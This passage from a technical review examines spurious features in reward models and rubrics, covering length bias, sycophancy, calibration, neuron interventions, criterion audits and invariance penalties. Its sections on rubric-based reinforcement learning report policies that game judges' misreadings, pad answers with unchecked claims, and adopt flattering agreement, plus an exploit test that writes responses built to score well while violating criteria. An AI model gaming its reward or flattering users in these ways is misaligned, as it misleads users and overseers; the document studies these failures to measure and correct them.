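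Correcting for position bias worked in only some models. On arithmetic, the DeBERTa model's standard deviation across positions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points, while the Skywork Llama model's barely changed, from 7.6 to 7.7. Combining the corrections lowered average accuracy on RewardBench2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues count this as no worse than the original, using a margin of five points. That margin is lenient, since about five points separate the benchmark's top five models.

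The method worked poorly on agreement with the user. On questions from the BigBench collection, removing the direction for agreement from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model cut agreement with wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%. But on questions that the model otherwise got wrong, agreement with correct suggestions also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. For AllenAI's model on arithmetic, agreement with wrong suggestions rose from 75.6% to 88.7%. Harmful and helpful agreement seem to look similar in the activations. Classifiers used to distinguish them scored between 0.49 and 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

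Fein and colleagues also class sensitivity to the style of particular language models as resistant. They measured how typical each response was of one language model compared with others, and correlated this with the response's score. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value and reached 0.37 for one combination of models. This test is only correlational, so it can't rule out that responses typical of some models are simply better. It is also unclear whether style has a more complex representation than length. After one direction was removed, classifiers detected style with scores of 0.53 to 0.62, compared with 0.51 to 0.77 for length.

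### Calibrating scores against length

An older correction leaves the network alone and adjusts its scores. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, assume that the score is the sum of a calibrated reward $r^*$ and a bias $b$ that depends only on the response's length $\ell$:

$$r(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + b(\ell)$$

The method estimates $b$ by fitting a smooth curve to a batch of scored responses, predicting score from length. At each length, a regression gives the most weight to responses of similar length and less weight to outliers. The method then subtracts the curve's prediction from each score. Calibrating 300,000 responses takes about 30 seconds on a single processor.

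The method assumes that length carries no information about quality in the batch. In the numerical example, the best linear score is $0.444c + 0.111s$. The fitted curve is $0.2s$, because longer answers also have better content, so the calibrated score is $0.444c - 0.089s$. This score is uncorrelated with length, but it penalises padding and useful words alike and explains only 35.6% of the variance in utility, compared with 50% for content evidence alone. If length were unrelated to utility in the batch, the curve would be $0.111s$ and calibration would remove exactly the right amount. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (2025) likewise attributes the lower accuracy of earlier corrections to ignoring length's legitimate influence, and proposes adjusting that influence to each query.

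Across 33 reward models on the original RewardBench, calibrating against length reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.29 to 0.02. When Huang and colleagues combined this calibration with a fixed penalty per character, accuracy rose by 3.1 points on average. Calibrating against the number of headers, lists and bold phrases instead of length raised accuracy by 1.9 points.

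Removing the correlation across a whole batch doesn't remove it among responses to the same prompt, which are the ones that best-of-N selection compares. Fein and colleagues tested both corrections with 64 responses per prompt. Calibration cut the average size of the overall correlation from 0.32 to 0.04, but the average within-prompt correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.12. Removing a probe direction lowered the within-prompt figure to 0.04. On school mathematics problems, the selected answer was correct 62.1% of the time without correction, 61.2% with calibration and 62.8% with the probe. The probe's gain came entirely from the DeBERTa model, as accuracy with the other four models changed by at most 0.2 points.

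### Fixing the activity of individual neurons

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, change activations throughout the network to keep five features of a response from affecting its score: length, the number of paragraphs, the share of its words that also appear in the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. Using 500 examples, they correlate each neuron's activity at the last token with each feature, and select the neurons with the most positive and most negative correlations. Whenever the model scores a response, they set these neurons to their median activity. The selected neurons then have the same activity for every response, so they cannot transmit differences in length or formatting to the score.

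The intervention affected 1.7% of the neurons in GRM, a model with 2 billion parameters, and 0.085% of those in a larger model, FsfairX. Shinoda and colleagues used RM-Bench to compare the intervention with calibration and with a penalty of one point per 1,000 characters. In this benchmark's easy pairs, the better answer has the more elaborate style, and in its hard pairs, the worse answer does. A model that ignored style would be equally accurate on both.

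| Model and correction | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, uncorrected | 86.7% | 45.7% | 68.0% |
| GRM, length penalty | 84.0% | 51.3% | 68.9% |
| GRM, calibration | 69.5% | 67.0% | 68.9% |
| GRM, neuron intervention | 86.2% | 47.6% | 68.6% |
| FsfairX, uncorrected | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX, length penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| FsfairX, calibration | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
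| FsfairX, neuron intervention | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

Calibration nearly equalised GRM's accuracy on the two kinds of pairs, but it gave FsfairX a strong bias against elaborate answers. The neuron intervention narrowed GRM's accuracy gap from 41.0 to 38.6 points and slightly widened FsfairX's. On these numbers, the intervention avoids a trade-off between easy and hard pairs mainly because it changes little, although Shinoda and colleagues present the lack of a trade-off as an advantage. It also lowered accuracy on RewardBench by about one point on pairs where the better answer had fewer paragraphs. Selecting neurons by correlation may contribute to these weak results, because a neuron that responds to careful content will also correlate with length.

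### The need for a named bias

All these corrections require someone to name the bias first. Calibration and neuron selection need a number for the feature in every response, and a probe needs contrasting examples. Shinoda and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how well their method works beyond the five features they chose. In the caption contest, a correction for length would have left the curly quotation marks in place until someone noticed them. Correcting a named feature may also lead a policy to rely instead on another that nobody has measured.

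## Spurious criteria in rubrics written in words

A rubric states its criteria in words, so nobody has to search a network's activations to find them. Spurious features can still affect the score through a criterion's wording, its weight, or the judge's reading of it. A criterion for medical answers may ask for "a thorough discussion of risks", which longer answers meet more easily. A weight estimated from data may reward something the rubric's authors wanted to discourage. A judge may credit an answer for warning that ibuprofen can damage the kidneys when the answer only mentions kidneys.

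### Mining criteria from preferences

Criteria inferred from preference data are especially likely to be proxies, because methods such as Auto-Rubric check them only against the labels. Spangher and colleagues gather such criteria with four published methods. One has a language model propose criteria that would predict the labels. Another trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a text's representation into many separate features, then keeps the features that best predict the labels and has a language model describe each one. Spangher and colleagues then refine each criterion, for instance by checking whether a judge applies it the same way twice. This refinement doesn't use the labels, so it can make a criterion more precise but not more relevant.

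For votes on Reddit jokes, one of the two strongest criteria was "virality/shareability". The paper describes it as comedy mechanics, but a judge applying it has to guess how popular a joke will be, which is close to restating the label.

Sensible wording can also hide overfitting. Spangher and colleagues reimplemented a method in which a language model repeatedly revises the instructions for writing a rubric, to widen the score gap between liked and disliked jokes. The gap grew from 1.44 to 2.10 points on a ten-point scale for the 48 training jokes but did not improve for held-out jokes. The revisions had moved towards "earned" surprise and "emotional truth", which sound like reasonable standards for a joke.

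### Channel tests, path tests and adjudication

Spangher and colleagues use an audit with three main parts to find criteria that predict labels without capturing quality. One part, the channel tests, examines what a criterion responds to in the text. In one test, the judge scores copies of the texts with their words in random order. Scrambling destroys an argument or a joke's timing but preserves length and vocabulary. If a criterion for "a well-built surprise" still separates liked jokes from disliked ones, it must be responding to something other than surprise. Another channel test trains a classifier to predict the label from short runs of characters and checks how closely the criterion's scores follow the classifier's.

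Path tests check whether a criterion predicts the label only because of some other variable. For example, horror prompts may attract more first-person stories and more votes. First-person narration would then predict votes across all stories, but not among horror stories alone.

Finally, a language model checks whether the criterion measures how the text was captured or selected, or the context in which it appeared, rather than the quality of the work. A second model resolves disagreements.

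To validate the audit, Spangher and colleagues used the footnote mark they had added mostly to liked jokes. They wrote two criteria that respond to the mark. One described it literally, and the other disguised it as a point of craft, "typographic closure after the punchline". The table compares these with two genuine criteria. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen liked joke scores higher than a randomly chosen disliked one, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is chance.

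| Criterion | Share of variance explained by length, formatting and the mark | Correlation with the character classifier | AUC on all jokes | AUC among jokes alike in the mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Footnote mark, disguised as craft | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Footnote mark, described literally | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| The joke has a reveal that a reader can locate | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
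| The point survives as a quotable line | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

The disguised criterion failed all three tests shown, but two of them required the experimenters to know about the mark already. One included the mark as an explanatory variable, and the other grouped the jokes by it. Only the character classifier could have revealed the mark to someone who didn't already suspect it. The scrambling test missed the mark because it was no longer at the end of the text.

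The statistical tests contributed little on ordinary criteria. They flagged none of the 112 criteria that Spangher and colleagues recorded as measuring quality, and only 6 of the 68 recorded as nuisances. Only the language model's judgment supports calling the other 62 nuisances. That model correctly classified all nine test criteria and 156 planted pairs, but in a later search on mathematics questions, both auditing models missed a planted probe.

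Unlike planted probes, ordinary criteria often have no known answer. The audit classed memorable titles as spurious for academic papers and a pun that "arrives already familiar" as spurious for jokes, but many readers would find an old pun less funny because they know it. Spangher and colleagues therefore describe the adjudication as a decision about what counts as quality, which the audit records so that others can challenge it.

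### Performance after controlling for spurious variables

Removing a spurious variable from a written rubric can be as simple as deleting a line. For comparison, Spangher and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on the texts and labels. This "full model" can use features that no criterion describes, including spurious ones. They deleted surface features such as signatures from the texts. When a spurious feature was present in more than 60% of the texts, they compared only texts that matched on that feature. Finally, they used linear regression to predict the model's score from the remaining spurious variables and subtracted the prediction from the score.

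On votes for stories written to Reddit prompts, subtracting the effects of up to 70 variables lowered the full model's AUC from 0.79 towards 0.73. On jokes, subtracting the effects of 58 variables lowered it from 0.75 to 0.64. The model's advantage over chance shrank by about a fifth on stories and by over two fifths on jokes.

These losses don't show how much the full model relied on spurious features, because the subtraction also removes any real quality that varies with them. Spangher and colleagues also caution that such controls, like controls for length, change what is being measured. After the subtraction, the full model beat chance on 12 of 13 tasks but beat the written criteria on only three. On the other ten, it is unclear whether the rubric left out something people value or something spurious.

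Adding the spurious variables to the written criteria for stories raised the AUC from 0.67 to 0.69, so selecting criteria by accuracy would keep the spurious variables.

### Fitted weights and sign constraints

Fitting the weights can reverse the intent behind the criteria, even when they come from a document that states that intent. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 criteria, and used 89 of them in their experiments. The judge scores sycophancy by checking whether a response differs in substance from fresh responses to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed, so agreeing with a user who is right need not count as sycophantic.

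Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B each ranked candidate responses with the constitution as guidance, and scored the same responses on the criteria. For each model, Gaebler and colleagues then fitted the criteria weights that best reproduced its rankings. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, close to zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. Because the rankings came from language models, these weights are not evidence about human raters.

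Gemma's positive weight need not mean that it prefers sycophantic responses. Suppose a ranker values warmth $w$ and slightly dislikes sycophancy $z$, so that it ranks responses by $w - 0.2z$. Both features have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. The judge's score for warmth, $m$, equals $w$ plus independent noise with variance 1. The best linear fit to the ranker's preferences is then

$$0.43\,m + 0.09\,z$$

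Like length in the earlier example, sycophancy gets a positive weight because the other evidence is noisy. A policy trained on this score therefore earns more reward by being more sycophantic.

Gaebler and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to refit the weights under sign constraints that barred positive weights on undesirable behaviors and negative weights on desirable ones. They left two criteria about political argument unconstrained. The results were qualitatively similar to those with the original weights. In the invented example, the constraint would set the weight on sycophancy to zero and raise the weight on measured warmth to 0.45. This would remove the reward for sycophancy but would not restore the ranker's penalty of 0.2.

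The other remedy was to add a penalty on sycophancy by hand. Gaebler and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the highest-scoring candidate for each training prompt. The models then rated the same text on a five-point scale after the user said they liked or disliked it. Stronger penalties substantially reduced the difference in ratings for all three models. The effect carried over to arguments, although the training texts were poems and mathematical solutions.

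Some of the difference remained, and Gaebler and colleagues attribute this partly to grading errors. Even with a heavy penalty, a sycophantic response can win if the judge mistakenly gives it a low sycophancy score, and adjusting the weight can't correct that mistake.

### How judges misread criteria

Misreadings do more damage once a policy learns to exploit them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* trained policies with one judge and used three stronger models to check each criterion that the judge newly credited. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge on medical prompts, the three models unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited rubric weight early in training, rising to 65% later. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

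The paper sorted 53,447 mistaken credits into three kinds. In 36% of cases, the judge gave credit when the response met only part of a compound requirement. In 35%, it credited content that the response had only implied or left out, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or the right general topic instead of the specific claim. For the criterion "warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and harm the kidneys when taken with some blood pressure medicines", a judge might credit an answer that mentions only blood pressure, one that just says to ask a pharmacist, or one that says painkillers can affect the kidneys.

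GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions. The paper takes this as a sign of fundamental limits in checking rubrics. But the proportions may be similar partly because a single language model wrote the mistake descriptions that the paper then grouped.

Judges can also disagree about individual criteria while predicting labels about equally well. Spangher and colleagues used six other judges to rescore a set of criteria for bounty awards on a mathematics website. Each judge's median rank correlation with the original judge's scores, taken across criteria, was between 0.16 and 0.45. Yet the AUC of the whole set, which also included program-based checks, fell only from 0.72 to between 0.70 and 0.71. A fitted weight therefore applies to a criterion as one judge scores it, and may mean something different if a developer changes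 the judge.

### Criteria that reward inclusion

A judge that reads every criterion correctly can still favor worse answers if the rubric leaves out important faults. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria from the rubrics for 500 prompts. Presence-based criteria, which an answer satisfies by including something such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight. Absence-based criteria, which cover undesirable content and, in the paper's classification, also include checks of whether claims are true, carried 8.6%.

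Over training, the share of presence-based criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. If these percentages are weighted averages, the presence-based criteria added about 13 points out of 100 to the reward, and the absence-based criteria subtracted about 0.2.

Each presence-based criterion may be a core criterion by itself, as the warning about kidney damage is. But a long list of them rewards each addition and gives little reason to check whether the added claims are true or worth reading.

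On medical prompts with GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, the panel of three stronger models preferred the trained policy to the original on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. On seven-point scales, ratings rose by 1.07 points for completeness but fell by 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. The panel's preference for shorter answers may explain part of the reversal, and patients may not share that preference, but the lower rating for factual correctness is harder to attribute to taste.

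The paper describes its analysis of presence-based criteria as correlational. Gains on these criteria coincided with longer answers and more incorrect claims, but the paper did not vary the balance of the rubric. Training two policies on rubrics that differ only in the weight of absence-based criteria would be a more direct test, and the paper mentions such reweighting as a next step.

The imbalance appears in rubrics written by people as well as those written by language models. In HealthBench, whose criteria come from physicians, presence-based criteria carry 76.1% of the weight and absence-based ones 22.5%. A physician who can list the facts a good answer needs still can't anticipate every way an answer might mislead.

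### Comparing sources of rubrics

Different methods of writing rubrics fail in different ways. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) compares its method for mining reusable rubrics with five others. One of these, AgentEval, starts from a description of the task, and the other four infer criteria from preference pairs. The paper tests each rubric together with a judge, because the same judge with a different rubric is in effect a different evaluator.

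To measure how easily a policy could exploit a rubric, they had one language model write responses designed to score highly on a criterion while violating its intent. The judge scored these responses, and another model, which couldn't see the scores, decided whether each high-scoring response violated the criterion. The exploit rate is the share of attempts that scored at least 7 out of 10 and that this model confirmed as violations. Roy and colleagues measured agreement between three judges with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

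| Rubric | Agreement between judges | Exploit rate | Accuracy on held-out preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse CAI | 0.56 | 52% | 67.5% |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.32 | 30% | 68.7% |
| AutoRule | 0.51 | 50% | 68.2% |
| CritiQ | 0.36 | 44% | 68.1% |
| AgentEval | 0.58 | 33% | 68.2% |
| PReMISE, as discovered | 0.53 | 46% | 65.0% |
| PReMISE, after selecting criteria | 0.50 | 43% | 68.6% |
| PReMISE, after rewording criteria | 0.52 | 36% | 64.9% |

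The five existing methods differ in accuracy by at most 1.2 points, but their exploit rates range from 30% to 52%. Agreement between judges is also a poor guide to robustness. Judges agreed far more when using Inverse CAI's rubrics than when using Auto-Rubric's, but Inverse CAI's exploit rate was much higher. No method was best on every measure. Auto-Rubric had the lowest exploit rate of the five, but in a test on one data set, its criteria applied to only 3% of prompts on average.

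Roy and colleagues repaired their own rubrics in two ways. The first drops criteria on which the preferred response does not score higher often enough. They give length as an example, since it may distinguish many pairs even though raters prefer the longer response in only about half of them. This selection raised accuracy by 3.6 points. However, it would not remove criteria that predict preferences for the wrong reason, such as length where raters reliably choose the longer answer, or flattery that raters enjoy.

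The second repair changes the rubric's wording. A language model sees cases in which the judge wrongly accepted a response, and proposes changes such as a cap on the score or a clause about what not to reward. Roy and colleagues accept a change if it lowers the exploit rate on a development set without reducing agreement between judges on that set. On average, the exploit rate fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, but accuracy barely changed, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the benefit. The exploit rates are uncertain because a majority of three human annotators confirmed only 72.7% of the exploits that the checking model reported.

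### The limits of a fixed list

No finite list of criteria can cover every possible preference. Gupta and colleagues state this as a theorem and use it to argue that a language model should write new criteria for each prompt. Let $c_1, \dots, c_n$ be any fixed criteria that assign numbers to prompt-response pairs. The theorem says that some true reward $R$ exists for which

$$\min_{\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_n,\,\beta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(R - \sum_{i=1}^n \alpha_i c_i - \beta\Big)^2\Big] = \mathrm{Var}(R)$$

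The proof uses a reward $R$ that is uncorrelated with every criterion, so the best weighted sum of the criteria does no better than always predicting the average. Suppose the only criterion is length, with a score $c$ of −1 for short answers, 0 for medium ones and 1 for long ones, and each length is equally common. If readers dislike medium answers, so that $R = -2$ for those and $R = 1$ for the others, $R$ is uncorrelated with length. The best linear prediction is always 0, with an average squared error of 2. Yet length determines $R$ exactly, since $R = 3c^2 - 2$. The theorem therefore limits only weighted sums of the criteria, and other ways of combining them may do better.

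Gupta and colleagues assume that the reward and all the criteria vary, and that spurious criteria are uncorrelated with relevant ones. The result on fixed lists doesn't need the second assumption, but it does need enough distinct responses for an uncorrelated reward to exist. A companion theorem states that a model using only relevant criteria has a lower error than one with some spurious criteria. The second assumption matters for this theorem, and it excludes the common case in which longer responses also tend to be more careful.

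The theorem also isn't a reason to prefer new criteria to fixed ones. Suppose a language model always writes $n$ criteria and always gives the same criteria for the same prompt. The score on the first criterion it writes is then a function of the prompt and response, and so are the other scores. The theorem applies to these $n$ functions too, so some reward is uncorrelated with all of them. Gupta and colleagues describe their results as insight into how fixed criteria fail, rather than as a refutation of those criteria's performance in practice.

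The practical argument for writing new criteria for each prompt is that a history essay and assembly instructions call for different standards. But this makes the criteria harder to check. A developer can easily read a fixed list of 20 criteria, whereas seven for each of 40,000 prompts add up to 280,000.

### Checking criteria against outside outcomes

Researchers can also test a rubric by checking whether its criteria predict outcomes that its writers don't control. Spangher and colleagues use labels such as whether someone accepted an answer and how often researchers cited a paper. On a mathematics website, automated correctness checks barely predicted which answer the person asking would accept, with an AUC of at most 0.55. Written criteria, such as whether the argument was brief and clear, reached 0.65 to 0.66. Correctness is still a core criterion for a mathematical answer. The checks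 may have been crude, or most of the competing answers may have been correct.

Different outcomes can also support different criteria. Among academic papers, the criteria that predicted citations and those that predicted prizes had a rank correlation of only 0.47. Citations follow fashion, and the audit classed fashionable vocabulary as a spurious criterion for citations. Validating a rubric against citations could therefore confirm a spurious criterion.

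When the full model and the written criteria picked different papers from the same group as the most cited, the full model was right 4.4 times as often. The written criteria therefore miss something that predicts citations, but it is unclear how much of that is quality, because the full model can also learn fashionable vocabulary.

### The value of readable criteria

The best evidence in favor of rubrics comes from an experiment on gender bias by Gaebler and colleagues. They had models recommend one of two jobs to a person, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. They then altered the preference labels to favor the stereotypical choice. Neural reward models trained on these labels largely passed the bias on to the policies. Rubric-based rewards passed on little of it, even without sign constraints. The rubric could record that a response treated comparable people differently,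 but it had no criterion for which group benefited, so fitting it to the altered labels could not directly reward stereotypes.

Leaving a criterion out of a rubric protects against bias only if that criterion should not affect the score. But the rubrics in the medical experiments left out penalties for false or needless content. Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that a policy may shift towards behavior that the rubric does not cover. Their policies learned from a fixed pool of candidate responses, so the experiments don't show what a policy would do if it could search freely for high-scoring responses.

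An unwanted criterion is much easier to correct in a rubric than in a neural reward model once someone has identified it. Gaebler and colleagues could change the weight on sycophancy directly, whereas removing a direction for agreement from a reward model's activations also weakened justified agreement. Identifying the criterion is harder, because plausible wording can hide what a criterion measures. A reader could easily accept "typographic closure after the punchline" as a standard of good comic writing and not discover that it rewards footnote marks until someone removes the marks from the jokes and scores them again.

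## Penalties that make the score invariant

Developers can also discourage a spurious criterion during reward model training by adding an invariance penalty to the loss. The penalty increases the more the score depends on a specified feature, such as length. Ideally, it would compare each response's score with that of a copy that differs only in length, but preference data rarely contain such copies. Published penalties therefore compare the scores of long and short responses that also differ in other ways, so they can penalise a reward model that already ignores length.

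### From invariance to independence

Wang and colleagues start from counterfactual invariance, which requires that the score stay the same when only the feature $Z$ changes. They divide the prompt-response pair $T$ according to what $Z$ affects. The part that $Z$ does not affect is $T^{Z,\perp}$, and a score is counterfactually invariant exactly when it depends on nothing else. In their causal graph, $Z$ and $T^{Z,\perp}$ have no common cause, so they are statistically independent. A score computed from $T^{Z,\perp}$ alone is then independent of $Z$ too:

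$$r(T) \perp Z$$

If $Z$ is length, long and short responses must have the same distribution of scores, which anyone can check on ordinary data. If Wang and colleagues' graph is right, every invariant score meets this condition, but they acknowledge that a score can meet it and still change when someone pads a response. They hope the condition rules out enough reward models to steer training towards an invariant one.

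### Maximum mean discrepancy

A penalty needs a number for how far two distributions of scores differ. Comparing averages isn't enough, because long responses could have the same average score as short ones but a wider spread. Wang and colleagues use maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which searches a family $\mathcal{F}$ of smooth functions of limited size for the one whose average differs most between the two groups:

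$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \big(\mathbb{E}_{a \sim P}[f(a)] - \mathbb{E}_{b \sim Q}[f(b)]\big)^2$$

The search has an exact solution if the family comes from a kernel $k$, a function that measures how similar two scores are:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(a,a')] + \mathbb{E}[k(b,b')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)]$$

Here $a$ and $a'$ are independent draws from the first group, and $b$ and $b'$ from the second. The value is large when scores resemble others in their own group more than scores in the other group. With the kernel $k(a,b) = e^{-(a-b)^2/2}$, the value is 0.79 if every long response scores 1 and every short one scores 0. If half of the long responses score 1, the other half score −1 and all short ones score 0, the averages are equal but the value is still 0.35. With this kernel, the value is zero only if the two groups have identical score distributions.

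Because length takes many values, Wang and colleagues sort responses into $M$ bins by length and add up the MMD between every pair of bins. The full loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big] + \lambda \sum_{m,m'} \mathrm{MMD}(p_m, p_{m'})$$

where $p_m$ is the distribution of scores in bin $m$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. For length, they tried 10, 20 and 30 bins and values of $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 100. Their batches held 128 examples. If each example is a pair of responses, 30 bins leave fewer than nine responses in each, so a penalty computed on one batch would be a noisy estimate.

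Their description is also somewhat unclear about where the penalty applies. They first define it on the network's internal representation, but the full loss applies it to the score. Penalising the representation is stricter, because if the representation is independent of length, so is any score computed from it, but a score can be independent of length even when the representation still encodes it.

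Like calibration, the penalty pools responses to different prompts, so it can miss a preference for length among responses to the same prompt. Suppose some prompts need much longer answers than others, and the longer of the two answers to each prompt scores 1 while the shorter scores 0. Every length bin except the shortest and longest then contains about as many ones as zeros, so the penalty is close to zero even though the longer answer always scores higher. Training can reach such a solution because adding any constant to all scores for a prompt leaves the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged.

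### When careful authors write more

A good evaluator can violate the independence condition, as in the earlier numerical example, where careful authors write longer answers. The score $c$ uses only evidence about content and is counterfactually invariant to padding. But $c$ and length $s$ both rise with utility $u$, so they are not independent (their correlation is 0.32).

A strong penalty would push the score towards $c - 0.2s$, the only weighted sum of the two measurements, up to scale, that is independent of length. Calibration against length produced the same score, which explains 35.6% of the variance in utility, compared with 50% for $c$. The penalty would make the score depend on padding, which it did not before.

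The derivation fails here because the writer's care is a common cause of length and content. Veitch and colleagues, whose work Wang and colleagues build on, give this as their main limitation. They warn that the procedure discards more information than necessary when a common cause links the feature with the part of the text that the feature doesn't affect.

A different condition works in the example. It requires the score to be independent of length among answers of equal utility:

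$$r \perp s \mid u$$

At a fixed $u$, content evidence and length vary only through their separate noise, so $c$ satisfies this condition. Any weighted sum that includes length violates it. A penalty based on this condition would therefore leave $c$ unchanged and remove length from a score that used it.

### Which causal graph calls for which condition

Veitch and colleagues prove that the right condition depends on how the data arose. The text may influence the label, as when readers decide whether a review is helpful, or the label may influence the text, as when a critic's rating of a film shapes the review.

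| How the data arose | Condition that an invariant predictor $f$ satisfies |
|---|---|
| The label $Y$ influences the text | $f \perp Z \mid Y$ |
| The text influences the label, and a common cause may link $Y$ and $Z$ | $f \perp Z$ |
| The text influences the label, selection may link $Y$ and $Z$, and the association is purely spurious | $f \perp Z \mid Y$ |

The second row assumes no selection, and the third assumes no common cause. The marginal condition, $f \perp Z$, and the conditional one, $f \perp Z \mid Y$, are generally incompatible, so choosing the wrong one can do significant harm.

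Veitch and colleagues tested this with the language model BERT on clothing reviews. They planted a meaningless signal by changing common words, for example "the" to "thexxxxx", and correlated it with the star rating. Because the rating influences the text, the conditional penalty is the right one. With that penalty, the share of predictions that flipped when they switched the signal fell to 1.4%. The lowest share with the marginal penalty was 2.8%, and that model had very low accuracy on ordinary data. In another test where the label influenced the text, the marginal penalty made the model more sensitive to swapped adjectives than it was with no penalty.

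Preference data don't fit either graph neatly. Raters read the responses before they choose, so the text influences the label, which suggests the marginal condition. But in the careful-author example, utility is correlated with length before any rater sees the response, which calls for conditioning on utility. The theorem uses a single variable $Y$ for the evaluator's target, but in preference learning the label and utility are different variables.

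### Chosen and rejected responses as a substitute for utility

Wang and colleagues call their basic penalty unconditional. They also tried a conditional version, which applies the penalty separately to chosen and rejected responses. This would amount to conditioning on utility if all chosen responses were equally good and all rejected ones equally bad. But a label usually records only which of two responses was preferred, so quality can vary within each group.

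In the careful-author example, suppose raters compare two random answers and always choose the one with higher utility. The variance of utility among chosen answers is still 0.68, compared with 1 among all answers. Removing the correlation between score and length within each group gives $c - 0.15s$, which explains 40.2% of the variance of utility. If raters instead follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the labels contain less information about utility and the figure falls to about 37%. The split therefore recovers only a small part of what the unconditional penalty loses.

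If the correlation comes from rater bias, the unconditional penalty is the better choice. Suppose content quality $q$ and flattery $z$ are independent, each with variance 1, and raters choose the response with the higher $q + z$. Because $q$ and $z$ are independent across all responses, a strong unconditional penalty leads to the desired score, $q$. Among the chosen responses, those with less flattery tend to have better content, because they needed it to be chosen. Removing the correlation separately within the chosen and rejected responses therefore gives $q + 0.19z$, which still rewards flattery.

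| Why the feature predicts labels | Score to aim for | Unconditional penalty | Penalty within chosen and rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful authors write longer answers | $c$ | $c - 0.20s$ | $c - 0.15s$ |
| Raters enjoy flattery that is unrelated to quality | $q$ | $q$ | $q + 0.19z$ |

When both causes are present, neither penalty gives the right score. A developer could have experts rate the utility of a sample of responses and apply the penalty among responses with similar ratings.

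### Four experiments

Wang and colleagues tested both versions with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. For sycophancy, they used the pairs described earlier, in which the planted phrase "Yes, you are right." usually appeared in the chosen response. They trained policies on each reward model, drew 50 responses to each test prompt, and counted the prompts for which all 50 contained the phrase. This happened for 92.67% of prompts with the plain reward model, 62.64% with the unconditional penalty and 19.78% with the conditional one, averaged over three runs.

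The conditional version suits this experiment unusually well because the chosen response is the correct one, so splitting by label also splits by utility. Even a reward model that scored correctness perfectly would violate the unconditional condition, because 80% of responses with the phrase are correct, compared with 20% of those without it. Strict independence would require the reward model to deduct 0.6 of the value of a correct answer for using the phrase. That should suppress the phrase more than the conditional version does, but in the experiment the unconditional penalty suppressed it less. Perhaps this penalty conflicted so much with the preference loss that training ended in a compromise between the two.

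Counting only prompts where all 50 responses contain the phrase also makes the improvement hard to interpret. If a policy used the phrase at the same rate for every prompt, a 19.78% share of prompts would mean about 97% of its responses contained the phrase, compared with 99.8% for the plain model. Rates probably differ between prompts, so the true reduction may be much larger. The results don't include the percentage of individual responses that contain the phrase or the accuracy of the answers.

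To study length bias, Wang and colleagues trained on the Alpaca data set and compared 60 combinations of bins, $\lambda$ and KL penalty with 56 baseline runs, some of which subtracted a fixed amount for length. At a given length, policies trained with the MMD penalty generally did better against the starting model than the baseline policies. Reward models with a larger $\lambda$ also ranked shorter responses higher. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a reduction in length bias, but a penalty so strong that it also punished useful words would have the same effect.

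The third experiment tested concept bias, a tendency to associate a topic with a label. It used collections of reviews altered so that all positive reviews concerned one topic, such as food. Each prompt contained a review, the chosen response gave the correct sentiment, and the rejected response gave the wrong one. The table averages the published results over the three topics in each collection. Bias is the average size of the tendency to link the topic with one sentiment, and zero is best.

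| Reviews | Reward model | Accuracy when topic is absent | Accuracy when topic is present | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Plain | 69.0% | 70.1% | 13.9 |
| Yelp | Unconditional penalty | 97.2% | 97.7% | 3.8 |
| Yelp | Conditional penalty | 98.1% | 98.6% | 0.6 |
| IMDB | Plain | 74.4% | 73.9% | 18.2 |
| IMDB | Unconditional penalty | 87.9% | 88.0% | 11.7 |
| IMDB | Conditional penalty | 60.6% | 57.6% | 6.2 |
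| Amazon | Plain | 59.4% | 67.0% | 9.9 |
| Amazon | Unconditional penalty | 58.3% | 65.3% | 2.3 |
| Amazon | Conditional penalty | 84.2% | 82.4% | 1.8 |

On the IMDB film reviews, the conditional penalty cut the bias by two thirds, but accuracy fell to within 11 points of chance. A model that guesses at random has no topic bias, so a low bias figure is only an improvement if the model remains accurate. Neither version was better on all three collections, and Wang and colleagues leave the trade-off between them to future work.

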